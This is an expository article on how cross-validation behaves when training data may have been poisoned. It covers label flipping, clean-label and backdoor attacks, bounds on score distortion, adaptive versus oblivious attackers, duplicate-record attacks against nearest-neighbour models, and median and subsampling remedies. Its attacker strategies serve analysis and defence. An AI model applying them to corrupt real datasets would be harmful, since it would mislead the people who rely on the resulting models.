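# Cross-validation on data that may have been tampered with

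## What cross-validation measures and what tampering changes

Cross-validation estimates how well a predictive model will perform on data outside its training set. A model is a rule for predicting something, such as whether an email is spam. A training algorithm derives the rule from a dataset of records, each pairing an input (the text of an email) with a label ("spam" or "legitimate"). A model can fit its training records closely and still do badly on new ones, a failure called overfitting, so its error on the training records is a poor guide. Cross-validation holds out part of the dataset, trains on the rest, tests on the held-out part, and repeats this until every record has been in the held-out part once. Analysts use the result to report a model's accuracy, choose between models and tune their settings.

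If someone altered records or labels before the analyst received the dataset, the held-out parts contain alterations too, so cross-validation may not reveal the problem. Security researchers call such deliberate tampering data poisoning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 100 papers on the subject, cites an industry survey in which poisoning was the largest concern of organisations that deploy machine learning.

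### The k-fold procedure

Suppose an analyst wants to build a spam filter from 100 labelled emails. For five-fold cross-validation, the analyst shuffles the emails and splits them into five folds of 20, then trains a model on folds 2 to 5 and counts its mistakes on fold 1. The analyst does the same for each of the other folds, each time training a new model on the remaining four. These five models are called fold models.

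| Held-out fold | Training folds | Mistakes on the 20 held-out emails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |

The fold models made 12 mistakes on 100 emails, so the cross-validation score is an error of 12%. In general, with n records in k folds, let e_i be the loss on record i when the fold model that never trained on it predicts its label. For classification, e_i is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The score is the average:

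score = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n) / n

In this formula, an answer is "wrong" if it differs from the label in the dataset, whether or not that label is true.

The analyst usually discards the fold models and trains a final model on all 100 emails. For linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that a score like the 12% estimates the average error of models trained on many datasets from the same population, not the error of the final model. Under the usual assumption of Gaussian noise, and with the inputs fixed, the score is even statistically independent of the final model's error. The usual margin of error is also too narrow, because every record is used in both training and testing. In one simulation with 90 records and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the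 time. So even on untampered data, the score measures how a training method performs on whichever population produced the dataset, with more noise than the standard formula suggests.

Many analysts skip the rotation and hold out a single random portion of the data. Tampering affects this method too, because the held-out records come from the same pool. If an attacker has altered 100 of a dataset's 1,000 records, a random holdout of 200 will contain about 20 altered records, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in a billion. For a dataset in which every image has been altered, *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) reports about 100% accuracy on altered validation images and 10 to 15% on clean ones.

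### Three errors that an honest dataset keeps together

On untampered data there is one error to estimate. Tampering splits it into three:

- The *clean error* is the trained model's error on fresh records that nobody has altered.
- The *tampered-data error* is the same model's error on fresh records altered in the same way as the dataset.
- The *untampered baseline* is the clean error that the model would have had if its training data had been left alone.

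The damage done by the attacker is the clean error minus the untampered baseline.

Consider an attacker who picks a share ε of the records at random and alters them by some fixed rule. The dataset is then a random sample from a mixture, with a proportion 1 − ε of honest records and ε of altered ones. Cross-validation works as intended on this mixture, and what it estimates is

tampered-data error = (1 − ε) × clean error + ε × error on altered records.

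Suppose the spam filter would have an error of 5% if trained on honest data. The attacker flips 10% of the training labels at random, and the resulting filter has a clean error of 8%. Suppose we then test it on 1,000 fresh emails with 10% of their labels flipped in the same way. It misclassifies 8% of the 900 emails with true labels, which is 72 mistakes. It correctly classifies 92 of the 100 emails with flipped labels, but each of these counts as a mistake because the label is false. The total is 164 mistakes, a tampered-data error of 16.4%.

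A cross-validation score on the tampered dataset will be near 16.4% (slightly higher, since each fold model trains on only four fifths of the data). This is a correct estimate of the error on tampered data, but it is about twice the clean error. Even an analyst who knew the 5% baseline and subtracted it would put the damage at 11.4 points, when it is 3. The analyst also couldn't detect an attack from the score alone, because an honest dataset on a harder problem could produce the same 16.4%.

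The score can also be wrong in the other direction. Rearranging the formula shows that the gap between tampered-data error and clean error is ε times the difference between the model's error on altered records and its error on unaltered ones. The model can't predict random flips, so its error is higher on altered records and the score is too pessimistic. If the alteration follows a pattern that the model can learn, its error may be lower on altered records, which would make the score too optimistic.

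Measuring the damage requires an untampered test set and an untampered copy of the training data, which the recipient of a tampered dataset normally lacks. Experimenters who do the tampering themselves have both. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three standard classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They then replaced 5, 10 or 20% of the labels with random wrong ones, retrained the classifiers, and tested them on 2,000 clean images. With 20% of the labels replaced, the error of logistic regression rose from 9.95% to 17%, a damage of about 7 points. The error of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, rose from 5.25% to 6%.

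The experiment did not include cross-validation, but the arithmetic above gives a rough idea of the result. Nearly every held-out image with a flipped label would have counted as a mistake, whatever the model predicted. The score would have been about 33% for logistic regression and about 25% for the random forest, which the attack had hardly harmed. The smaller differences in the experiment deserve some caution because each condition was run only once. For example, on Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection of clothing images, a linear support vector machine lost 6.6 points with 10% of labels flipped and only 6 points with 20%.

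### Describing the attacker

How much the three errors differ depends on what the attacker can do. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Later taxonomies, including one from the US standards agency NIST (2025), keep much the same division.

An attacker's capability depends first on which part of a record they can change. Some attackers can change only labels. Cinà and colleagues mention a group of extremists who submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to corrupt Google's image search. Others can change only inputs, for instance because the victim's own staff assign the labels. If every altered record still has a correct label, the tampering is a clean-label attack. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, points out that such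 attacks survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. The most powerful attackers can insert or replace whole records. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes bounded attacks, in which the attacker may change a limited number of records by a limited amount, from arbitrary ones, in which the replacement can be anything.

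The tampered share, ε, varies widely. *SAGE* describes earlier work on datasets that consist of links to images on the web. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the links still pointed to. In a collection of 400 million images, that is about 40,000 images. Biggio and colleagues let the share in their experiments run up to one half, because they considered an attacker unlikely to control most of the training data. That assumption is reasonable for an attacker who slips records into another party's collection, but less so for one who supplies the whole dataset.

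The attacker's knowledge matters because the most harmful alteration depends on the other records and on the training algorithm. An oblivious attacker, like the label-flipper in the example above, fixes the alterations before seeing the sample. An adaptive attacker sees the whole sample first and can pick the records whose alteration will do the most harm. Researchers often assume a white-box attacker, who also knows the model and its parameters. Cinà and colleagues concede that this assumption is not always realistic, but it allows a worst-case analysis. An attacker with less information can train a substitute model on similar data and design the alterations against that. These alterations often work against the real target too.

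Finally, attackers have different goals. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to make the clean error as high as possible. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to cause one chosen error, such as getting a particular email past the filter. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to behave differently only when an input contains a chosen mark, called the trigger, so that the filter treats any email with a certain odd phrase as legitimate. In the last two cases, the attacker has good reason to leave the rest of the model's performance unchanged.

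### The case for trusting the score

An analyst who quotes the cross-validation score as the error to expect in use relies on four premises:

1. The held-out records come from the population that the model will meet.
2. Their labels are right.
3. They are independent of the fold model's training data.
4. Average error is what matters.

If the premises about population, labels and independence hold, the cross-validation score is a fair estimate of the average error in use, apart from noise and the effect of slightly smaller training sets. The estimate is useful if the premise about average error also holds. Any of these four premises can fail on data nobody has tampered with, but an attacker can choose which one fails and how.

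Altering inputs or inserting whole records undermines the premise that the dataset represents the population the model will be used on. Shuffling ensures that held-out records resemble training records, but it doesn't make either resemble next month's emails. If the attacker has planted a pattern that real emails lack, the fold models can use it to classify held-out records, an advantage the final model won't have on real emails.

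Cross-validation assumes that the labels are right, and label flipping makes some of them wrong. Random flips make correct predictions count as mistakes, as in the worked example, while systematic flips can hide real mistakes. If an attacker relabels all spam from one sender as legitimate, the fold models learn to classify that sender's mail as legitimate, and the held-out labels match their predictions. The score then looks excellent even though the filter lets that sender's spam through. A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct, so an audit that finds no wrong labels doesn't show that the dataset is safe.

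Inserting many copies or near-copies of a record breaks the independence between records. Suppose an attacker adds 50 near-copies of one mislabelled email. When one of them falls in the held-out fold of a five-fold split, about 39 of the other 49 are in the training data, so the model has in effect been trained on the test record with its wrong label. Correlation between records can bias cross-validation even when nobody has tampered with the data. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) derives an explicit expression for this bias, and a common remedy is to keep related records in the same fold. Adaptive attackers can also break independence without copying records. Biggio and colleagues note that in some attacks each new record is a function of the training set so far, so the altered records are not independent draws from any fixed population.

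Targeted attacks and backdoors violate the premise that average error is what matters. Misclassifying one chosen email among 10,000 changes the error by a hundredth of a percentage point. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that targeted attacks leave no trace in the overall distribution, and they advise defenders to look for the individual records that are easiest to attack. Backdoors also have little effect on average error. When Khan and Abusaqer stamped a small white square on some of the MNIST training images and relabelled them as zeros, accuracy on a clean test set moved by at most 1.15 points, but the models classified at least 98% of stamped test images as zeros. Because the test set was already clean, repairing the other three premises would not have exposed the attack. Most real attacks violate several premises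 at once, and this one also altered inputs and labels.

### Early objections

Doubts about using cross-validation where there is an adversary go back at least to *Evaluation of Classifiers* (Cárdenas and Baras, 2006). Cárdenas and Baras described cross-validation as part of the accepted method for evaluating learning algorithms, a method computer security had borrowed from fields without adversaries. They warned that such tools rely on assumptions, and that "the first thing that an attacker will do is violate the set of assumptions" behind them. Good average performance might therefore mislead, so they proposed measuring performance under the worst attack that a defined class of attackers could mount.

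In one of their examples, an intrusion detector raises an alarm on 75% of intrusions and on 50% of normal events. The operator must decide when to investigate, and the attacker controls only how often intrusions happen. If the operator follows every alarm, the probability of a wrong decision is 25% when every event is an intrusion and rises towards 50% as intrusions become rare. An ordinary test would report a figure between these two that depends on the mix of events in the test data, and the attacker could then make that figure wrong by changing the mix. If the operator instead ignores one alarm in five, at random, the probability of a wrong decision is 40% however often intrusions happen, so this attacker cannot change it.

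Here the attacker acts on the data the system receives in use. Cárdenas and Baras said they had not considered an adversary who puts errors into the training labels, so their objection addresses the premises about population and average error but not tampered training data.

Biggio and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that k-fold cross-validation and bootstrapping (a related method that resamples records with replacement) both assume that data in operation follow the same distribution as the data collected during design, which they call the stationarity assumption. An adversary who reacts to the classifier breaks this assumption, and the designer cannot easily predict how the data will change. They concluded that these classical methods cannot be used to evaluate security, and proposed simulating attacks instead.

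Biggio and colleagues' objection also needs some adjustment before it applies to a tampered dataset. They treat the design data as sound and assume the attack comes later, either on the inputs to the finished classifier or on new data used to retrain it. If the attacker has already tampered with the design data, the folds still differ from the data the classifier receives in use, but now because the folds contain the tampering. Biggio and colleagues briefly address this case, advising designers to filter out attack records if an adversary may have some control over the collected data, but they leave the redesign of that step to future work.

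Keevers (2019) states the conclusion most bluntly. The abstract of *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, calls cross-validation unsuitable for dealing with malicious input. This is weak evidence about tampered training data, because the report's examples of malicious input were all manipulated at the time of use, such as a stop sign that image-recognition software mistook for a speed limit sign after someone stuck white tape on it. The report mentions poisoned datasets only in one cell of a table, where it recommends models that are robust against them.

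In discussing data quality, Keevers argues that cross-validation checks whether a model is consistent with the data, but not whether the data are good, so a model built on poor data can score well and still predict poorly in the real world. Keevers was thinking of miscalibrated sensors and disputed medical diagnoses, not attackers. But the argument applies however the data went wrong, and an attacker can aim for a model that scores well and predicts poorly.

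## How far a small share of altered records can move the score

An attacker who wants a model that scores well but predicts poorly can act only through the records they control. If they control only a few, averaging limits how far they can move the cross-validation score from the fold models' error on the dataset's original records. That error usually matches the clean error, but an attacker who has seen the whole sample can make the two differ.

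### The bound for fixed fold models

Suppose an attacker has altered 50 of 1,000 records, so that ε = 5%, and ten-fold cross-validation gives a score of 12%, or 120 mistakes. If we put the 50 original records back in their held-out places and score the same ten models without retraining them, the results for the other 950 records stay the same. The number of mistakes could fall as low as 70, if all 50 altered records counted as mistakes and the models classify all 50 originals correctly. It could rise as high as 170, if the models got all 50 altered records right and get all 50 originals wrong. The models' error on the 1,000 original records therefore lies between 7% and 17%.

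In general, let e_i be the loss on record i as it stands in the dataset, and o_i the loss of the same fold model on the original version of that record. The two can differ only for the εn altered records, and by at most 1 for each:

|score − error on original records| = |(e_1 − o_1) + … + (e_n − o_n)| / n ≤ ε

This bound holds for any training algorithm, any kind of alteration and any attacker. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) gives a similar bound that compares the whole dataset with its unaltered part, but it uses 2ε when ε would be enough.

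Lecué and Lerasle also explain why the bound depends on how the analyst measures error. A wrong classification has a loss of at most 1, but squared error, the usual measure for models that predict numbers, has no upper limit. Suppose a regression model has an average squared error of 4 on 1,000 records. If the attacker changes one label so that it lies 100 units from the prediction, that record adds 10,000 / 1,000 = 10 to the average. The score rises from 4 to about 14, with only 0.1% of the records altered. An analyst can restore a bound by capping the loss on each record, which limits the change in the score to ε times the cap.

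To use the bound, the analyst has to assume a value for ε. If ε is 0.01%, the share an attacker could have reached by buying expired web domains, the score can move by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. At 50% the bound rules out very little, and at 100% it rules out nothing. It also doesn't limit how far the score is from the untampered baseline, because the fold models in the calculation were trained on tampered data. The score can be very close to the error on the original records while both are far above the error that untampered training data would have given.

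### From the original records to new ones

The analyst wants to know the error on new emails. The original emails, including those the attacker removed, are a representative sample, so they can stand in for new ones as long as each fold's model is independent of the originals it is tested on. That independence depends on when the attacker chose the alterations.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, precisely define adaptive and oblivious attackers. The adaptive attacker may change up to εn of the n sampled records in any way. The oblivious attacker replaces the honest distribution with another within total variation distance ε, and the dataset then consists of independent draws from it. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

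One such event is "this model misclassifies the record". Its probability under the honest distribution is the model's clean error, and its probability under the altered distribution is the tampered-data error, so the two differ by at most ε. Since the score estimates the tampered-data error, it follows for an oblivious attacker that

|score − clean error| ≤ ε + sampling error,

where the clean error is the average over the fold models. For a score of 12% on 1,000 records, the standard 95% margin for sampling error is about 2 points (somewhat too narrow for cross-validation, as Bates and colleagues showed). With ε = 5%, the clean error is then somewhere between about 5% and 19%.

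An attacker can reach the limit in either direction. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) recounts an argument by Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz that also applies to the spam filter. Suppose one newsletter makes up 10% of all email, and the filter classifies everything else perfectly. The attacker flips the label on a random half of the newsletter's copies, which is 5% of the records. The dataset now looks the same whether the newsletter is spam or legitimate. Whichever way the filter classifies the newsletter, about half of its labels will disagree, so the score is about 5%. The clean error is 0% if the filter guessed right and 10% if it guessed wrong. Both differ from the score by about ε, and no analysis of this dataset could determine which is true.

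### An attacker who has seen the sample

The bound on the original records also holds for an adaptive attacker, but such an attacker can make performance on those records a poor predictor of performance on new ones. Each fold's model trains on altered records from the other folds. If the attacker designed those alterations after seeing the held-out original records, the model can contain information about the records used to test it.

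*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case. In email terms, every email in the population has the same label, and there are at least 100 times as many possible emails as records in the dataset. The training algorithm usually returns a perfect model. In a small share of runs, say 10%, it instead searches the training data for a special record whose input is a list of emails, and returns a model that is right about the listed emails and wrong about all others. The attacker replaces some records with a special record that lists every email in the original sample. All labels in the dataset are still correct.

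A model from one of these bad runs classifies every held-out record correctly, altered or original, so its test error is 0 even though its clean error is at least 99%. Shuffling doesn't help, because the list covers the whole dataset and the attacker doesn't need to know which records the analyst will hold out.

On honest data, an analyst could train several models, test them on a holdout set and discard the bad ones. In this example, the bad models have perfect scores, so the analyst picks a bad model about as often as the algorithm produces one. The proof covers holdout sets of any size and tampered shares from 1% to 49%. No real training algorithm behaves this way, but the example rules out any guarantee that covers all algorithms and depends only on ε and the number of records.

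A guarantee becomes possible if the algorithm can return only models from a class of limited capacity. The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the models in a class can assign every possible combination of two labels. It is 1 for rules that label a number as positive when it exceeds some threshold, and 11 for linear classifiers with ten features. A standard result, which Blanc uses, is that with high probability *every* model in such a class has nearly the same error on an honest sample as on the population. The attacker can influence which model the algorithm returns, but every model it might return satisfies the bound. Applied to k folds of m records each, with VC dimension d, this gives

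|score − clean error| ≤ ε + C × (√((d + 1)/m) + √(log(k/δ)/m)),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant that does not depend on the data.

The extra term is large unless each fold contains many records. For linear classifiers with ten features and folds of 100 records, √(12/100) is 0.35, or 35 percentage points, before multiplying by C. With folds of 10,000 records, it falls to 3.5 points. For a method that can memorise any dataset, d is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

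A weaker attacker, who can only add correctly labelled records after seeing the sample, can do similar damage. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies the one-inclusion graph algorithm, among others, which is built on the leave-one-out principle. Leave-one-out is cross-validation with one record in each fold, and it relies on every record in an honest sample being an equally good stand-in for a new record. For a class of VC dimension 1, Larsen and colleagues prove that an attacker who doubles the size of the dataset can force this algorithm to an expected clean error of 25%.

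On any correctly labelled dataset from such a class, the algorithm makes at most one leave-one-out mistake. If such a dataset had 500 genuine records and 500 added ones, the leave-one-out error rate would be at most 0.1%.

If the attacker must choose the added records without seeing the sample, the same algorithm keeps its usual guarantee, an expected error proportional to d/n for n honest records. Larsen and colleagues also show that a simpler algorithm works against an adaptive attacker, who does see the sample. It returns any rule in the class consistent with all the records, and its expected error is of order (d/n) × log(n/d), however many records the attacker adds. Because the added records are correctly labeled, the true rule is always consistent with them.

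### A worked example with copied records

Copying is the simplest way to make training records match held-out ones. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training records and gives each new input the label of the most similar stored record. If the labels in a population are coin flips, unrelated to the inputs, every model has a clean error of 50%.

Suppose an attacker takes an untampered dataset of 1,000 records and replaces 100 of them (10%), chosen at random, with exact copies of 100 others, including their labels. The dataset now contains 200 records that have a duplicate and 800 that don't.

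In ten-fold cross-validation, a record's twin lands in the same fold with probability 99/999, or about 10%. The other 90% of the time, the fold model has stored the twin and returns its label, which is correct. The expected number of mistakes is

800 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.099 × 0.5 ≈ 410,

so the expected score is about 41%, though nothing in this dataset is predictable.

The gap of 9 points has two sources. On the 1,000 original records, the same fold models would have an expected error of 45.5%, so about 4.5 points of the gap come from the copies in the held-out folds, which is the effect that ε limits. The other 4.5 points arise because the copies in the training data reveal the labels of the originals they match.

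If the analyst keeps each record and its copy in the same fold, no model trains on a copy of a held-out record, and the expected score returns to 50%. *Stratified cross-validation for unbiased and privacy-preserving federated learning* (2020) recommends this kind of grouping for hospital data, where the same patient may appear more than once.

Grouping requires the analyst to find the copies, and in real datasets an attacker's copies would be mixed with many ordinary duplicates. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of scanned documents, found that 35.2% of the test documents and 35.4% of the validation documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. Many came from forms and invoices that reuse a template. The audit concluded that the duplicates run through the whole collection, so a new random split wouldn't remove them. *Do We Train on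 Test Data?* (2019) reported lower rates for two popular image collections, 3.3% of test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100.

Such duplicates raise scores even when no attacker added them. *SNIP* (2021), a paper on removing duplicates from family medical histories, repeatedly split data containing duplicates into training and validation sets. As the share of duplicates grew, the cross-validated AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases above non-cases, became artificially high. On external data without duplicates, the models' predicted number of cases moved further from the actual number.

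### Choosing what to delete and what to copy

The attacker in the example chose records at random, which wastes most of the advantage of seeing the sample. An attacker who knows that the analyst will use nearest neighbours can find each record's nearest neighbour in the full dataset. About 500 of the 1,000 records will have a nearest neighbour with the opposite label, and cross-validation will misclassify nearly all of these. Copying one of them turns a likely mistake into a likely success, and the copy counts as a second success, while deleting one removes a likely mistake from the count.

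The expected results, with 100 replacements in every case, are roughly as follows.

| Records the attacker deletes | Records the attacker copies | Score | Error on original records | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 41% | 45.5% | 50% |
| Random | Likely mistakes | 37% | 41% | 50% |
| Likely mistakes | Likely mistakes | 33% | 41% | 50% |

In the last row, the gap between score and clean error is 17 points, well above the tampered share of 10%. The difference between the score and the error on the original records is still only about 8 points, as the ε bound requires. The rest comes from the effect of the copies on the originals. (Deleting records also changes the nearest neighbours of some that remain. The table leaves this out, and on balance it would lower the score a little further.)

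Keeping copies in the same fold would return the score under the last row's attack to about 50%, but the attacker can plan for this. Suppose they delete 100 records that cross-validation would probably misclassify and copy 100 that it would classify *correctly* anyway. Even with every pair kept in one fold, the expected score is about 41%. If the analyst finds and removes the copies, the remaining 900 records still give about 45%, because the hard records are missing and nothing in the dataset shows where they were.

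### Malicious and nasty noise

Learning theorists distinguish attackers who can choose which honest records to replace from attackers who cannot. Under malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, the attacker cannot choose. Each record independently has probability ε of coming under the attacker's control, and the attacker can replace it with anything. In the standard version, the attacker sees the records one at a time, without knowing the later ones. In a stronger version, the attacker sees the whole sample first, as in the second row of the table.

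Under nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the attacker sees the whole sample and also chooses which records to replace, as in the last row. The number of replacements has the same distribution as under malicious noise, with an average of εn.

Blanc and colleagues ask how much harder it is to learn under nasty noise. With unlimited computing time, the difference is small, because an exhaustive search for the rule that agrees with the most records keeps the error proportional to ε in both cases. Their theorems are about algorithms that run in reasonable (polynomial) time.

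If the algorithm must work for every possible distribution of inputs, malicious noise and nasty noise are nearly equivalent. Whenever an efficient algorithm can reach error a under malicious noise at rate ε, another can reach error of about a(1 − ε) + ε under nasty noise at the same rate. With ε = 5% and a = 5.3%, the error under nasty noise is about 10%.

If an efficient algorithm has to work for only one known distribution of inputs, the gap between the shares of malicious and nasty noise it can tolerate can be arbitrarily large. For any ratio r, there are learning problems that an efficient algorithm can solve to high accuracy when malicious noise affects a share ε of the records, but that no efficient algorithm can solve to even 51% accuracy when nasty noise affects a share ε/r. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography.

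The proof hides a secret key in the labels of certain records. An attacker limited to malicious noise can add a record with the opposite label, but the original remains, so the learner sees a contradiction and knows that this part of the key is unreliable. An attacker with nasty noise can replace the original with the false version, which leaves the learner no sign that anything is wrong.

The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictions, meaning their output doesn't change when the same input is added once with each label. Against such an algorithm, an attacker limited to malicious noise can imitate a replacement with two additions, one that cancels the original record and one that takes its place. Blanc and colleagues show that, under the same cryptographic assumption, the factor cannot be smaller than two.

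These theorems concern the accuracy of the learned model and don't apply directly to the cross-validation score. But being able to delete records helps an attacker in a similar way in both settings, by removing evidence from the dataset.

Blanc works out how much clean error the two kinds of noise can force on the best possible algorithm, when honest data would have allowed nearly perfect predictions. With ε = 5% and plenty of data, the figures are:

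| Kind of tampering | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise, ε/(1 − ε) or half of it | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Nasty noise, 2ε or 1.5ε | 10% | 7.5% |
| Nasty noise on labels only, 2ε or ε | 10% | 5% |

A model with fixed answers always gives the same input the same label. In the newsletter example, such a filter risks a 10% error, while one that labels each copy by coin toss has a 5% error whichever label is correct. If the algorithm also knows the distribution of inputs, randomised answers can reduce the figure for full nasty noise from 7.5% to 5%. Blanc notes that a large sample of trustworthy unlabelled inputs provides enough knowledge of the distribution for this.

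### Cross-validating a random subsample

An adaptive attacker does harm by matching altered records to particular originals. If the analyst draws a small random subsample and cross-validates only that, the subsample will leave out at least one record from most of the matching pairs. Blanc and Valiant prove that any procedure that succeeds on n records against an oblivious attacker also succeeds against the corresponding adaptive attacker if it runs on n records drawn at random from a large enough dataset.

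In the copying example, suppose the analyst cross-validates a random 100 of the 1,000 records. A record's twin is then in the training data only about 9% of the time, and the expected score rises from 41% to 49%. The attack in the last row of the table also weakens, with the score rising from 33% to 49%, because most of the neighbours it relied on are absent. A single score from 100 records has a standard error of 5 points, but the analyst can average over many subsamples. A more serious drawback is that each fold's model trains on 90 records instead of 900, so in a problem with something to learn, the score would measure a weaker model.

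The proven guarantee requires far more data than this. The full dataset must be larger than a constant times n⁴ × (ln D)², where n is the subsample size and D is the number of different records the attacker can turn any given record into. It must be larger still if the analyst wants a low probability of failure. For a subsample of 1,000, n⁴ alone is a trillion. Blanc and Valiant show that some polynomial increase is unavoidable, though not necessarily one this large.

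The factor involving D, the number of possible records, explains why subsampling fails against the attack that hides a list of emails in a record. A record that can list any subset of the emails has so many possible values that ln D exceeds the size of the dataset, and the list exposes the held-out emails no matter how few the analyst draws. If the number of possible records is infinite, there may be no sufficient sample size. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) shows that some families of distributions are learnable when an attacker adds records without seeing the sample, but not when the attacker sees it first.

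### Taking the median of the fold scores

Another possible remedy is to use the median of the fold scores instead of their average, because extreme values affect it less. If an attacker has corrupted two of ten folds, the median still falls within the range of the other eight scores.

The median fold score is reliable only if most folds contain no altered records, and shuffling makes that unlikely unless very few records are altered. With 50 altered records among 1,000, the chance that a given fold of 100 contains none of them is about 0.5%, and fewer than one shuffle in twenty would leave even one of the ten folds clean. To guarantee a clean majority, the analyst would need at least 101 folds of about ten records each. The median is a crude measure with folds that small. If the true error is 4%, about two thirds of the folds will contain no mistakes, so the median will be 0%.

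Even a fold that contains none of the 50 altered records is scored with a model trained on all of them. In the copying example, each of the ten folds has about 20 records with a twin, nearly all of those twins are in the training data, and the median across folds is about 41%, the same as the average.

Even on ordinary data, taking the median of the fold scores instead of the mean makes little difference. *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (2019) compared standard cross-validation with a version that combined the fold scores by a related method, using a separate 20% of each dataset as a check. The second version was slightly more stable in most cases. The paper suggests that the improvement was small because the fold scores were already similar. One would also expect similar fold scores when an attacker's records are spread evenly across the folds.

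Taking the median of the fold scores is more useful when regression data contain a few gross errors. If three of 1,000 records have wildly wrong labels, at least seven of ten folds are clean, and the huge squared errors in the others have little effect on the median. But the models tested on the clean folds were trained on all three bad records, and Lecué and Lerasle show that a single outlier can ruin the LASSO, a common form of linear regression.

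Kwon, Lecué and Lerasle (2018), in *A MOM-based ensemble method for robustness, subsampling and hyperparameter tuning*, change both the training and the scoring. Their alternative to cross-validation compares candidate models using medians of block averages, and aims to finish with a model trained on a large subsample that contains no corrupted records. This requires such subsamples to be reasonably common. If 5 of 1,000 records are corrupted, about 59% of random subsamples of 100 avoid them all, but if 50 are corrupted, only about 0.45% do.

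Guarantees for median-based methods may also depend on the attacker not having seen the data. In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for problems where the analyst cares about the average of the worst losses. Their method combines medians with a cap on individual losses. The theorem allows arbitrarily bad records, but only from an oblivious attacker, meaning one who has not seen the data.

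## Choosing between models when labels have been altered

Analysts often use cross-validation to choose between models. They score several candidates, or one candidate under several settings, and keep whichever has the lowest error. Only the order of the scores matters for this choice. If tampering added 10 points to every candidate's error, the scores would be badly wrong, but the analyst would still choose the right model. Whether tampering changes the order depends on which labels the attacker alters.

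### Random flips

Suppose an attacker flips each label in a two-class dataset with the same probability ρ, whatever the record contains and whatever its true label. A held-out record then counts as a mistake if the model is wrong and the label is true, or if the model is right and the label is false. (If both are wrong, they agree, and the record counts as a success.) Adding the two probabilities gives

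observed error = (1 − ρ) × clean error + ρ × (1 − clean error) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × clean error.

The cross-validation score estimates the observed error, which is the error on the tampered data. If ρ is 10% and the score is 18%, the clean error is (18% − 10%) / 0.8 = 10%. The accuracy of this correction depends on the value used for ρ, which the analyst rarely knows. With the same score, an analyst who assumed ρ was 5% would estimate the clean error at 14.4%.

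The analyst can compare models without knowing ρ. A second model with a clean error of 12% would score 19.6%, so the better model still leads, but by 1.6 points instead of 2. The better model leads for any ρ below 50%. At exactly 50%, every model has an expected score of 50%, and above that the worst model has the best expected score.

Random label flips shrink one model's lead over another, which makes the lead harder to tell from chance. Two models' scores differ only because of the records on which the models disagree. In a two-class problem, flipping the label of such a record makes the correct model count as wrong and the wrong one count as correct. Flipping a fraction ρ of the labels at random therefore multiplies the average difference in scores by 1 − 2ρ but leaves it about as variable as before. To compare the models as reliably as on clean labels, the analyst needs 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times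 as many records, which is 1.6 times as many at ρ = 10%, about 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

With K classes and flips spread evenly over the wrong labels, the factor 1 − 2ρ becomes 1 − Kρ/(K − 1). For ten classes, the better model keeps its expected lead until ρ reaches 90%, where the true label is only as common as each wrong one.

### Flips that depend on the true class

A spammer has good reason to relabel spam as legitimate and little reason to do the opposite. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem that covers such uneven relabeling for any number of classes. The theorem assumes that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the record's true class, and that within every class the true label remains more common than any single wrong one. It also assumes that the training algorithm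 could return a perfect model, one with a clean error of zero.

Under these assumptions, no model's accuracy on the altered data can exceed 1 − ε, where ε is the share of wrong labels, and only the perfect model reaches it. A model whose accuracy on the altered data approaches 1 − ε therefore also approaches perfect accuracy on clean data. This can hold even when more than half of the labels are wrong. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues flip 60% of the labels in a ten-class dataset, and the true label is still six times as common as any wrong one.

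The proof works out how far a model's accuracy on the altered data falls short of 1 − ε:

shortfall = sum of P(i) × C_ij × (T_ii − T_ij), over all pairs of different classes i and j

Here P(i) is the share of records whose true class is i, C_ij is the probability that the model predicts j for such a record, and T_ij is the probability that the record is labeled j. The weight of mistaking class i for class j is T_ii − T_ij. Because the true label is always the most common within each class, every weight is positive, so every kind of mistake lowers the model's measured accuracy and the perfect model ranks first.

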